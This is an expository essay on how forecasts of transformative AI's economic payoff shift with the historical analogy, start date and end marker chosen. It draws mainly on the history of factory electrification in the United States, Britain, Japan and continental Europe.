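# How sensitive forecasts of transformative AI are to the choice of historical comparison and start date

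## Forecasting AI from the history of technology

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often draw on the history of older technologies. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all took decades to raise productivity much, and many people expect AI to follow the same course. One explanation for the delay, published by the IMF (2025), is that steam-using industries were at first too small a part of the economy to lift its growth, and that each technology brought its full benefit only after firms had reorganised around it. Steam drew workers into factories, electricity required new production lines, and computing changed how firms ran their offices. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) see encouraging signs that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, will raise productivity, but they note that economies have usually absorbed revolutionary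 technologies slowly.

To turn a prediction of slow change into a date, a forecaster takes an interval from the history of technology and adds it to some year in the history of AI. One such interval is the forty years that, on one count, separated the first power stations from the productivity boom in American factories in the 1920s. But history offers many such intervals, which vary with the technology and the starting year chosen.

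### Arrival, spread and payoff

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition is based on effects, people who disagree about when it will arrive may have different events in mind. A computer scientist may mean the year when some system can do most of the work that people do. Others mean the year when most firms use AI, which is a question of diffusion, the spread of a technology among its possible users over time. An economist may mean the year when growth or productivity rises in the national statistics. Productivity could mean labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour worked, or total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined and is often used as a measure of technical progress.

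History offers different evidence on when transformative AI will arrive, how it will spread, and how the economy will respond. The relevant figure for spread is the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given place. The relevant figure for the economic response is the payoff lag, the time between a technology's start date (the year from which the forecaster counts its age) and a visible rise in productivity. Neither helps much in forecasting arrival, since both apply only to technologies that already exist. Forecasters of arrival need some other record, such as the number of years researchers have already spent trying to build general AI.

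Baily and colleagues treat these questions separately. They left open whether practical uses of AI would be important enough to raise productivity growth across the economy, even though AI systems had matched human performance on one benchmark test after another by 2025. Their light bulb example shows how a technology's spread and its benefits interact. Once cheap bulbs existed, workplaces adopted them gradually, and output per hour rose because people could see what they were doing and had fewer accidents. When nearly every workplace had bulbs, productivity stayed at its new level, but its growth returned to the old rate.

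Suppose a tool of this kind eventually raises output per hour by 10 per cent. If firms adopt it over ten years, it adds about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, which would be hard to miss. If they take forty years, it adds about a quarter of a point a year, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of booms and recessions. An economist watching the statistics might be able to date the benefit if adoption is fast but see no benefit at all if it is slow, even though the final gain is the same.

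### Reference classes

Reference class forecasting is the formal version of arguing from precedent. A reference class is the set of past cases whose typical outcome a forecaster uses to predict a new case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid the foundations in 1979, having found that people planning a project focus on its details and neglect how similar projects turned out. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, breaks the method into three steps. The forecaster picks a class of past projects broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, estimates the probability distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within that distribution.

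Flyvbjerg illustrates the method with a story from Kahneman, who was on a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long they thought the job would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished in eight years.

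The class was easy to choose there because the expert knew of several teams that had done the same kind of job, but the choice is often much harder. *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 studies of the method by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, cites average cost overruns of 40 per cent for rail projects and 157 per cent for Olympic Games. A railway line built to serve an Olympics belongs to both classes. If a city budgets $1 billion for the line, the rail average gives a final cost of about $1.4 billion, while the Olympic average gives nearly $2.6 billion.

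Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hajek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, says it arises when someone wants to assign a probability to a proposition that can be classified in several ways, and the probability can change with the classification. Choosing a narrower class does not necessarily solve the problem. Its members resemble the new case more closely, but there are fewer of them, so the estimate is less reliable. Cantarelli and colleagues describe this trade-off as a central difficulty of the method. Sometimes the narrow class is empty. Nobody had built a fusion power plant when one group of researchers set out to estimate what such plants would cost, so the group recommended a class of other projects with similar novelty and complexity. Someone must still judge what counts as similar novelty. Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes Kahneman and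 Dan Lovallo as saying that finding the right class "involves both art and science".

Flyvbjerg, who advocates the method, grants that choosing a historical comparison is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that precedent may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any so far. Both problems could well apply to transformative AI.

The same difficulty arises even with the more modest question of how generative AI will affect productivity. Baily and colleagues compare it with the light bulb, the electric dynamo and the compound microscope. The dynamo kept improving and led to many further inventions over a long period, so its effect on growth outlasted the bulb's. The microscope made research itself more efficient, which can raise productivity growth for even longer. They conclude that generative AI has the traits of both the dynamo and the microscope. This is good for growth,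 but it places generative AI in two classes with different typical outcomes, and a forecaster cannot determine from the averages how much weight to give each class.

Many analogies for AI also omit the second of Flyvbjerg's steps, which is to establish a distribution of outcomes. A forecaster who knows only that electricity took forty years cannot tell whether that lag is typical or unusual.

### Which technologies count as general-purpose

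Economists usually classify AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea in a 1995 paper. Their example was the electric motor, which cut factories' energy bills and also let manufacturers design more efficient factories.

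Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, adopt the same criteria but observe that most technologies meet each one to some degree. General-purpose technologies therefore differ from other technologies only in degree. Economists have to choose a cutoff, and they have chosen very different ones.

Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar defined general purpose technologies broadly in a 2005 book. The sixteen examples that Baily and colleagues adapt from it start with the domestication of plants, around 9000 to 8000 BCE, and run through writing, iron, the three-masted sailing ship and the factory system to the internet. The economic historian Alexander Field compared eleven such lists and, according to Ristuccia and Solomou's *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, found only steam, electricity and information technology on all of them.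 Ristuccia and Solomou doubt that even steam belongs, because in 1870, more than a century and a half after Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, coal mining, cotton textiles and metal manufacturing still accounted for two thirds of steam power. Excluding steam would leave only electricity and information technology.

Critics have complained for years about long lists of general purpose technologies. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand" and doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions. They suggested that some entries might be branches of deeper breakthroughs. Mokyr (2006), in *Economic Transformations*, a review of the 2005 book, asked why ships and printing presses qualified when the screw, the pulley and the lever did not. Field's examples were perhaps more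 damaging. The felt-tipped pen has general uses but hardly matters, while the cotton gin mattered a great deal despite having only one use.

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey reply in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that the pen has many close substitutes and so fails one of their six criteria. They add that technologies form a continuum, so any class economists define will have doubtful cases at its edge, and that nobody abandons the concept of monopoly because it has such cases. This seems a fair defence of a theoretical concept, but it helps a forecaster less, because there are so few general purpose technologies that one doubtful case can shift the average a long way.

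Bekar and colleagues refuse to define general-purpose technologies by their effect on the whole economy, because doing so would exclude lasers. Lasers meet all six criteria and are used in astronomy, hospitals and shops, but they fitted into the existing economy without the upheaval that most new general-purpose technologies brought. If an economist counts only technologies that later produced a surge in productivity, the prediction that AI will bring one follows from the definition. If lasers count too, AI could be a general-purpose technology without producing a surge.

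### The lag calculation

Many historical analogies come down to one line of arithmetic:

*forecast year = AI's start date + (past end marker − past start date)*

The end marker is the event that stops the count, such as half of factories using the technology or a rise in productivity growth. The calculation is simple, but every date in it is open to argument.

The time computers took to pay off depends on the start date chosen. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the era of information technology in 1971, the year of Intel's first microprocessor, but they acknowledge an earlier candidate, 1952, when a mainframe computer predicted the winner of the American presidential election. If the end date is 1997, during the productivity boom that information technology contributed to, the lag is 26 years from 1971 or 45 years from 1952. The AI era could also start at different dates, such as 2017, when researchers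 introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, or 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| AI's start date | Payoff, counting computers from 1971 | Payoff, counting computers from 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 (transformer) | 2043 | 2062 |
| 2022 (ChatGPT) | 2048 | 2067 |

These forecasts span 24 years, although they all use the same technology, country and end marker. A forecaster could also choose an earlier start date for AI, such as the release of ELIZA, a chatbot of the mid-1960s. With the shorter lag, that date would put AI's productivity boom in the early 1990s, but nobody has found one in that period.

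A forecast puts AI's benefits later if it uses an earlier start date for computers, and sooner if it uses an earlier start date for AI. These effects would cancel if the forecaster dated both technologies from the same stage of development and both had reached that stage equally fast. Jovanovic and Rousseau try to fix a common stage by starting each era when the technology reaches 1 per cent in the median industry. This gives 1971 for information technology and 1894 for electricity, well after Edison's light bulb of 1879 and the Pearl Street power station of 1882. The rule is sensible but not neutral, because they measure 1 per cent of horsepower for electricity and 1 per cent of the capital stock for computers. They also do not insist that 1 per cent is the right threshold.

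Technologies also pass through their stages at different speeds. Suppose, for illustration, that AI reached the 1 per cent mark in 2024. Counting from that mark for both computers and AI puts AI's payoff in 2050, while counting from a famous public demonstration of each (1952 for computers, 2022 for AI) puts it in 2067. The dates differ because computers took nineteen years to get from the demonstration to the 1 per cent mark, whereas AI is assumed to have taken two.

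Bekar and colleagues think that some arbitrariness in dating technologies is unavoidable. The electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but no single year in between marks the change. The same is true of the start and end of any historical era, such as the age of steam.

Besides the two start dates, the forecaster chooses a comparison technology, an end marker and a country. Jovanovic and Rousseau end the electric era at about 1929, when adoption levelled off, but someone interested in productivity would stop the count when growth picked up, which could be a different year. Most of the familiar numbers are American, and Ristuccia and Solomou found that the American link between electrification and productivity does not readily extend to other industrial economies.

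The last choice is whether to use data on plants, industries or nations. Early findings on generative AI differ widely between levels. Baily and colleagues cite one study in which call-centre staff became 14 per cent more productive with the technology and another in which programmers finished tasks almost 56 per cent faster. They also cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which more than 80 per cent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. The lag between the technology's arrival and its effect on productivity has therefore already ended if a forecaster counts to the first measured gain in a workplace, but it may last much longer if the forecaster counts until gains appear in company accounts or national statistics.

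A forecaster can test how much these choices matter by changing one, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. The replacement has to be one that an informed person could defend, since some arbitrary choice would overturn any forecast. The result also depends on how precise the conclusion is. All four dates in the table differ, so a forecast of 2048 fails the test, but a forecast of "not before 2040" is consistent with all of them. The latter might still fail if electricity replaced computers as the comparison, or if the end marker were not 1997, and each of those changes needs its own calculation. Changing one choice at a time also shows which disagreements are worth pursuing. In the table, changing the start date for computers moves the answer by nineteen years, while changing the start date for AI moves it by only five.

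## The forty-year lag of electricity in American factories

The forty-year figure comes from the economic historian Paul David, who wanted to explain why American productivity grew so slowly in the 1970s and 1980s while firms were buying computers. The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *Computer And Dynamo* (1989), David replied that people could have said the same in 1900 about dynamos, the machines that generate electric current.

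In a shorter version of the argument, published in 1990, David counted about four decades from the first central power stations in 1881 to the early 1920s, when electrification began to raise productivity growth in manufacturing. Some accounts begin a year later. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Thomas Edison built stations in Manhattan and London in 1881 and was selling power within a year.

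The figure is based on statistics on the spread of electric motors and on productivity. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Trend growth in labour productivity also rose, from 1.5 per cent a year before the First World War to 5.1 per cent in the 1920s.

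Nearly half of the forty years passed before electricity drove 5 percent of factory machinery. It spread quickly in the second half, but productivity growth stayed low until almost the end. An explanation of the lag has to account for both the slow initial adoption and the low productivity growth once electricity was spreading quickly.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

A steam-powered factory of the 1880s drove its machines from a single engine. The engine turned long iron or steel shafts under the ceiling of each floor. Belts connected these to shorter shafts, and more belts ran down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room. According to estimates Devine collected, turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of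 the engine's power.

Manufacturers first used electric motors in place of steam engines, connected to the same shafts. At one textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The change was worth making if a river some distance away could supply cheap power by wire, but work inside the building went on as before.

During the 1890s engineers began to divide the long shafts into shorter ones, each turned by its own motor. Under this system, called group drive, each shaft served one group of machines, so a department could shut down or work overtime on its own. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but energy for driving machinery was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent.

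The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and no shafts were needed. Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead where belts had been in the way. Roofs and walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, so builders could put up light, single-storey factories in which materials moved steadily from one end to the other. Workers could also change one part of the plant without stopping the rest. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor who had gathered manufacturers' reports, told fellow engineers that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

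Some engineers thus knew about the benefits twenty years before they showed up in national statistics. Why did most factories wait?

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old plants that still worked. Suppose an old steam mill makes a bolt of cloth for $10 in wages, materials and coal. A new electric mill could make it for $9, plus $2 a bolt to pay for the building. The steam mill's owner does better to keep it, since the money spent on it is already gone. Someone without a mill would have to pay for a building in any case, and would choose the electric one. Under these conditions, a better technology spreads only as fast as old factories wear out or demand grows enough to justify new ones. Meanwhile, many owners added motors to their existing shafts, paying for more equipment without getting the savings of a new layout.

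Another obstacle was that makers had designed machine tools for belts and pulleys. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their models for unit drive. As late as 1928, a textbook described the built-in motor as only a trend.

The supply of power also slowed electrification. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, and many small firms could not afford the power plant this required. By 1919 utilities supplied 57 per cent. Large steam turbines had made central generation cheaper, and utility rates fell substantially in real terms from about 1914 to 1917. David and Wright stress that politics mattered as well as engineering. Utilities had largely moved from regulation by town governments to regulation by states, and holding companies could raise money for regional networks. Cheap power arrived just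 before the 1920s, when the investment climate was good and many firms were ready to build.

This account is persuasive, but nobody collected comprehensive figures on unit drive. Devine inferred from engineers' debates, the slow redesign of machine tools and the late arrival of utility power that it became common only after the First World War. Group drive still had defenders in 1926. The census figures measure how much of factories' power was electric, not how many factories had reorganised around it. In 1919, when half of all drive was electric, the share of machines with their own motors was probably much lower.

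### Counting from other years

The same records support several other counts of the lag. The earliest of the usual start dates is 1879, the year of Edison's lamp. Another is 1883, when Devine says a factory probably first used electricity to drive machinery. A later possible start is 1895, Devine's date for the first phase of the alternating-current power system at Niagara Falls. Alternating current could be sent long distances cheaply, and utilities increasingly supplied it from then on.

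Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the era to 1894, when electricity supplied 1 per cent of horsepower in the median industry. This measure excludes lighting, and early adopters such as printers could not set the date alone because half of all industries had to reach the threshold.

The end date also depends on the marker chosen. Half of factory power was electric by 1919 and nearly 80 per cent by 1929. The productivity surge is harder to date because David and Wright give total factor productivity only by decade. The table uses 1921, the year implied by David's forty-year lag, but a date a few years earlier or later would be just as reasonable.

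| Start date | Years to half of factory power (1919) | Years to the productivity surge (about 1921) | Years to nearly 80 per cent of factory power (1929) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1879, Edison's lamp | 40 | 42 | 50 |
| 1881, first central stations | 38 | 40 | 48 |
| 1883, first motor in a factory | 36 | 38 | 46 |
| 1894, Jovanovic and Rousseau's rule | 25 | 27 | 35 |
| 1895, Niagara Falls | 24 | 26 | 34 |

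The lags range from 24 to 50 years. Moving the start date from the lamp to Niagara shortens the lag by sixteen years, while moving the end marker from 1919 to 1929 lengthens it by ten. "More than twenty years" seems a safe description of the country as a whole because it is true of every cell, whereas "forty years" is true of only two.

The lamp was a lighting product, so its invention is weak evidence of when factories could use electric power. The first factory motors are not much better as a start date, because most motors before 1885 had less than one horsepower. The mid-1890s are probably the best start for measuring how long a usable technology took to raise productivity, which gives a lag of 26 or 27 years. The early 1880s are better for measuring how long the public waited between first hearing of electric power and seeing its effects on productivity.

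The choice of dates can also change the apparent relation between a technology and growth. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that productivity growth tended to be lower in the eras of electricity and information technology than at other times, with a slowdown at the start of each, but their electric era also includes the boom of the 1920s. A forecaster would expect a general-purpose technology to bring slow growth if they used the average of the whole electric era, but a surge if they used only its last decade.

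All of the end markers in the table refer to manufacturing, where the change was greatest. Kendrick's estimates, which David and Wright use, put the rise in total factor productivity over the decade at 76 per cent in manufacturing, 22 per cent in the private economy as a whole, and 14 per cent on farms. The surge can disappear in averages over longer periods. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, cites estimates for the American economy that adjust for the changing quality of labour and capital and show total factor productivity growing at about 1.4 per cent a year from 1890 to 1929 and at almost the same rate from 1929 to 1966. The first average combines the 1920s with the slow decades before them, so nobody could detect or date the surge from these two figures alone.

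### Factories near cheap electricity

National figures also combine factories that could buy cheap power in the 1890s with factories that had to wait until the 1920s for it. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) separates them, using census data on manufacturing by industry and county from 1890 to 1940. The data cover 142 industries in 134 mostly large urban areas and, in most years, account for a third to a half of American manufacturing.

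The method relies on two early differences. Some industries needed far more power than others, whatever its source, and some counties were close to hydroelectric plants, which produced electricity much more cheaply than most alternatives but could not yet send it far. If electricity raised productivity, then productivity should have grown more in industries that needed a lot of power than in other industries, and this gap should have been largest in counties near a hydroelectric plant.

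For each census year, the researchers estimated an equation of this form:

*growth in labour productivity since 1890 = γ × (energy intensity × hydropower nearby) + industry effect + county effect + error*

Energy intensity is the horsepower an industry used per unit of output nationally in 1890, before electricity had spread. "Hydropower nearby" equals one if there was a hydropower plant within 70 kilometres of the county's centre and zero otherwise. The industry effect removes changes that affected an industry everywhere, such as a better way of making steel. The county effect removes advantages shared by all of a county's industries, such as a good harbour. With both removed, γ measures the extra growth of energy-intensive industries in places with cheap electricity.

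By 1900, being near a hydroelectric plant had raised the productivity of an industry at the 75th percentile of energy intensity by 4 per cent relative to one at the 25th percentile. The difference grew to 10 to 11 per cent by 1920 and stayed at about that level until 1940. The researchers found no such difference in 1880, which makes it less likely that the counties near these plants had always suited energy-intensive industries.

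A gain in 1900 implies a lag of at most 19 years counting from the first central stations, or six years counting from 1894, the start date Jovanovic and Rousseau use.

Fiszbein and colleagues found a much shorter lag than the one in David's account, and they tested why by leaving out the counties and comparing only industries. The gains then became visible only in 1930, twenty to thirty years later than in their main results, because an industry's average dilutes gains made by only some of its factories. If a fifth of the factories in an industry that used a lot of power stood near a hydroelectric plant and became 5 per cent more productive, the industry's average would rise by only 1 per cent, which is easy to miss among everything else that affects an industry over ten years. The average rose clearly only once cheap power had reached most of the other factories.

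On this reading, the long national lag was mostly the time electricity took to reach factories. Energy-intensive industries near hydropower reorganised within about ten years, which conflicts with the common view that manufacturers needed decades to learn how. These industries used more capital per worker, employed a smaller share of skilled craftsmen and a larger share of production workers, and divided the work among more occupations. By 1895, about 10 per cent of manufacturing patents already involved electricity. One early adopter was a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina. Its riverbank was too steep for ordinary water power, so in 1894 it began to run on alternating-current motors that General Electric had built for it. The motors were reportedly at least six times as powerful as any the company had made before.

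The effect on jobs depended on firm size. In industries where firms had been small in 1890, output and employment both grew, while industries with large firms became more productive without employing more workers.

The date of 1900 is less secure than the later results. The researchers know how much electricity each industry used in each county only for 1920, so for other years they infer it from location. Their main map of hydroelectric plants dates from 1912, and some of those plants may not have existed in 1900. When they used only plants from a 1900 list, the results became much noisier, though a gain still appeared by 1920. Their estimates for 1920 imply that 1 per cent more electric horsepower per unit of value added went with 1.5 per cent higher labour productivity, a surprisingly large effect for an input that made up so little of a factory's costs. Reorganisation may explain it,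 or places with hydropower may have had some other advantage that particularly helped industries that used a lot of power. Because the method compares industries with one another, it cannot measure how much electricity added to productivity in the country as a whole.

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) is a useful check because it follows individual factories. The original census returns for this period no longer exist, so Damron used reports from North Carolina's labour department to trace 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent over those years. Damron compared each mill before and after it electrified, allowing for changes that affected all mills in a given year. Labour productivity rose by about 10 per cent and total factor productivity by about 9 per cent, relative to mills that had not switched.

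The data on output begin in 1912, so these gains must have appeared within fourteen years of the switch, and quite possibly much sooner. The lag inside the mills was therefore nowhere near forty years. The comparison removes lasting differences between mills, such as a good location, but if a mill hired a better manager in the same year it bought motors, electricity would still look more effective than it was.

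Damron also found evidence for the older explanation about reorganisation. Mills that ran on electricity alone produced roughly 11 per cent more per worker than mills without it, while those that combined it with steam or water power produced barely more. This comparison between mills is weaker evidence than the before-and-after results, but it is what one would expect if attaching a motor to old shafting did little good. Electrified mills had more spindles and horsepower per worker, but these explain only a small part of the gain. The electrified mills also did not run more night shifts or, as far as Damron could tell, make better cloth. Better layout is the most likely remaining explanation, though the reports contain no floor plans to confirm it.

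Many mills did not switch to electricity, which is odd if the gains were that large. Steam-powered mills switched sooner than water-powered ones, whose power cost little once the wheel was in place. Large mills switched sooner than small ones, presumably because they could spread the cost of conversion over more cloth. After 1915, the great majority of new mills chose electricity. Of the 136 that entered after 1919, only nineteen went without it. Three of those nineteen had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity.

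Damron found that, outside the textile industry, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electrified than those over 70 kilometres away, while factories in between had no advantage. Fiszbein and colleagues also found a local advantage, but their distance of 70 kilometres fits poorly with Damron's 30. However, they measured from the centres of large urban counties across the whole country.

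Together, the two studies suggest that most of the national lag came before factories adopted electricity, and that the wait afterwards was fairly short. Fiszbein and colleagues mainly blame the supply of power. Damron gives more weight to old equipment and shortage of capital, and the example of the steam mill shows why supply alone could not have been enough. Under either explanation, the forty-year figure depends on how fast power lines spread and factories wore out in the United States between the 1880s and the 1920s. A technology that needed no new lines or buildings could therefore have a much shorter lag, even if its users had just as much to learn.

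### Other causes of the 1920s boom

Around 1920, American factories were affected by falling immigration and rising wages as well as electrification. An average of more than a million immigrants a year had arrived from Europe in the decade before 1914. The First World War stopped this immigration, and Congress then sharply restricted it with new laws in the early 1920s. Relative to the general price level, an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 per cent more after 1920 than it had ten years earlier.

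David and Wright argue that this changed how firms treated their workers. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer. Many firms looked for high-school graduates, whose schooling suggested that they could follow instructions and adjust to new routines. These changes could have raised productivity even without electrification, and David and Wright describe the two as largely independent. They attribute the extraordinary growth of the 1920s to both happening at once.

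The effects of electrification and higher wages are hard to separate. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a handful of lucky inventions, but higher wages also affected every industry. The evidence on capital is more helpful. If firms had simply replaced expensive workers with machines, output per worker would have risen while output per unit of capital fell. In the 1920s both rose, and they tended to rise most in the same industries. Output per unit of capital also grew more where electrification had gone further, as expected if unit drive saved on shafting and buildings and kept materials moving.

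The two causes probably also strengthened each other. A breakdown or a careless worker could disrupt an integrated electric plant more than an old-fashioned workshop, so electrification made reliable employees more valuable just as firms were starting to look for them.

Damron cites growth-accounting studies, including David's, that credit electricity with a quarter to a half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity from 1919 to 1929. That growth was 5.3 per cent a year on one of David and Wright's measures, so electricity would account for 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points. Before the war, total factor productivity had grown by only about 0.7 per cent a year. Electricity alone would thus have produced a noticeable acceleration, and the early 1920s remain a reasonable end date for the lag. But the boom would have been much smaller, so a forecaster who expects another general-purpose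 technology to produce 5 per cent growth is also counting on something equivalent to the wage rise and the end of mass immigration.

Even the share credited to electricity depends on what one counts as electrical. Ford's assembly methods, automatic materials handling and continuous chemical processes all spread through industry in the same decade. David and Wright treat these as part of electrification. But some of the new handling equipment needed no electricity, and an economist who regarded mass production as a separate technology would give electricity less credit.

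When David and Wright wrote in 1999, they could have forecast the date of the computer boom by moving the dynamo's timeline forward eighty or ninety years. The comparison was tempting because by the late 1980s the American economy had computerised about as far as factories had electrified by the start of the century. Computers' share of equipment services had also grown at almost the same rate as the use of electric motors for individual machines between 1899 and 1914.

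They refused, writing that similar statistics are more likely to be a coincidence than a sign of the same causes. The history of electricity could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but it could not establish that a surge had to come, how fast computers would spread, or that their path would resemble the dynamo's. In 2000, David likewise called himself a cautious optimist, saying that such transitions usually take decades and that the eventual productivity gains are not guaranteed.

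David had also pointed out in the 1990 article that one part of the mechanism might not carry over to computers. A factory building wears out, which forces its owner to decide how to replace it, but a firm can work around its records and routines indefinitely because they do not wear out in the same way. That difference would make the computer's lag longer than electricity's, while not needing new buildings would make it shorter. The forty-year figure cannot be used to determine which effect is larger.

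David and Wright's deeper objection is that the path of a technology depends on decisions that people have yet to make. In America, these included the rules on how utilities could expand and the immigration laws of the 1920s. Someone in 1900 who knew everything about the spread of steam engines could not have predicted either.

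## Electrification in Britain, continental Europe and Japan

A forecaster who measured the electricity lag in another country would start from almost the same year. London had a central power station in 1881, and *Electric Grid of Japan before the Great Depression* dates Japan's first utility, Tokyo Electric Light, to 1883. Swedish factories also began to use electricity in the 1880s, at first for lighting. After that, countries differed in when and how quickly their factories switched to electric power and in how much productivity rose, and electrifying early did not guarantee a large gain.

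### When factories switched, and how fast

In Sweden, electric motors supplied 2.7 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1896 and 18.6 per cent in 1906. The share reached half in 1914–15 and 89 per cent in 1939, according to *Parallel Development?* (Edquist, 2007). Sweden reached half about five years before the United States.

The date at which the United States reached 50 per cent depends on which motors are counted. *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) gives two series. One counts motors that ran on electricity from either the factory itself or a utility, and reaches 50 per cent in 1919. The other counts only motors that ran on electricity from a utility, and stands at 32 per cent in 1919 and 49 per cent in 1927. The narrower definition would lengthen the lag before reaching half from 38 years to about 46. The Swedish figures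 use the wider definition, so 1919 is the fairer date to compare with them.

Britain is harder to rank because electrification varied so much between its industries. In engineering, shipbuilding and vehicles, 74 per cent of power was electric in 1912, compared with 65 per cent in the same American industries in 1909. In cotton, the British share was only 18 per cent in 1924, while American mills had reached 53 per cent by 1919. Edquist and Henrekson suggest that British mines and mills were reluctant to replace their steam engines because they had invested so much in them. This fits the example of the old steam mill that is still worth running. But they also cite Jovanovic and Rousseau's finding that the American industries quickest to switch had been heavy users of steam, so old engines are probably only part of the explanation.

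Britain's electricity supply was also less developed. Many small local companies had entered the business before 1914, and large stations serving whole regions came late. Parliament did not set up the Central Electricity Board until 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933.

Britain then seems to have caught up quickly. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, an expanded version of their 1999 paper, argue that electric power spread faster in British manufacturing than in American manufacturing after the First World War, and that its share was about the same in both by the end of the 1930s. They think this is typical of a follower, a country that adopts a technology developed elsewhere. A British manufacturer in 1930 could copy a working factory layout that American manufacturers had spent decades finding. The economist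 Thorstein Veblen made a similar argument in 1915 about the penalties of taking the lead, and Alexander Gerschenkron later wrote about the advantages of economic backwardness.

Japan is David and Wright's second example. Its cotton spinners were using electric drive by 1903 but mostly used group drive until the mid-1920s, when Japanese firms began making more small motors and unit drive spread. The economist Ryoshin Minami, whose history of Japanese factory power they rely on, found that by 1930 the switch to electricity had gone further in Japan than in the United States.

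Many small Japanese weaving workshops had never bought a steam engine because of the high fixed costs. Electric motors allowed them to go straight from hand looms to power looms. In the 1920s, small match factories also adopted small motors, along with German-designed machines, to survive competition from much larger firms. Unlike Lancashire cotton mills, these businesses had no steam plant to write off. Britain and Japan could both borrow American methods, so a late start probably shortens the adoption lag most where the previous technology was never widely used.

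### Did Britain really catch up?

Ristuccia and Solomou dispute David and Wright's account of Britain. They calculated how much electricity manufacturers used per worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the first four decades of the twentieth century. For much of that period, American factories used about three times as much per worker as European ones. On this measure, the other four countries stayed about fifteen years behind the United States, reaching roughly its 1907 level in the early 1920s and its 1920 level in the mid-1930s.

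Both accounts can be true because one measures the share of power that is electric and the other measures electric power per worker. Suppose a British workshop with ten workers uses 10 horsepower, all of it from electric motors, while an American workshop with ten workers uses 40 horsepower, 30 of it electric. The British workshop has the higher electric share, at 100% compared with 75%, but the American workshop has three times as much electric power per worker.

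Ristuccia and Solomou chose electricity consumption per worker partly because factories in different countries ran different numbers of shifts, which makes motor capacity a poor guide to how much the motors were used. Edquist defends electric motors' share of power as a measure because it shows how far motors had replaced shafts and belts, the change that David and Devine credited for the productivity gains. However, that share cannot distinguish group drive from unit drive.

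The share seems the better measure for a forecaster interested in the lag. British manufacturers paid about 50 per cent more for electricity than American ones in 1935, and Ristuccia and Solomou report that, relative to electricity, labour was at least twice as expensive in the United States as in the other four countries. American firms therefore had good reason to use more power per worker even after every country had finished electrifying. Some of the apparent fifteen-year delay may reflect a lasting difference in prices.

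### How much productivity rose

The table compares growth in manufacturing productivity before and after factories electrified. The total factor productivity figures come from David and Wright, the Swedish figures from Edquist and Henrekson, and the German and French figures from Ristuccia and Solomou.

| Country | Measure | Earlier growth, per cent a year | Later growth, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
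| United States | Total factor productivity | 0.7 (1889–1909) | 5.3 (1919–29) |
| Britain | Total factor productivity | 0.6 (1873–1913) | 1.9 (1924–37) |
| Japan | Total factor productivity | 2.2 (1908–20) | 4.3 (1920–30) |
| Sweden | Labour productivity | 1.5 (1896–1910) | 2.9 (1910–35) |
| Germany | Labour productivity | 2.1 (1886–1913) | 2.8 (1925–38) |
| France | Labour productivity | Under 1 (1872–1911) | About double in the 1920s, then stagnant |

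Growth rose in every country, at least for a time, but by very different amounts. It increased by 4.6 percentage points in the United States and by only 1.3 in Britain, though both started at almost the same rate.

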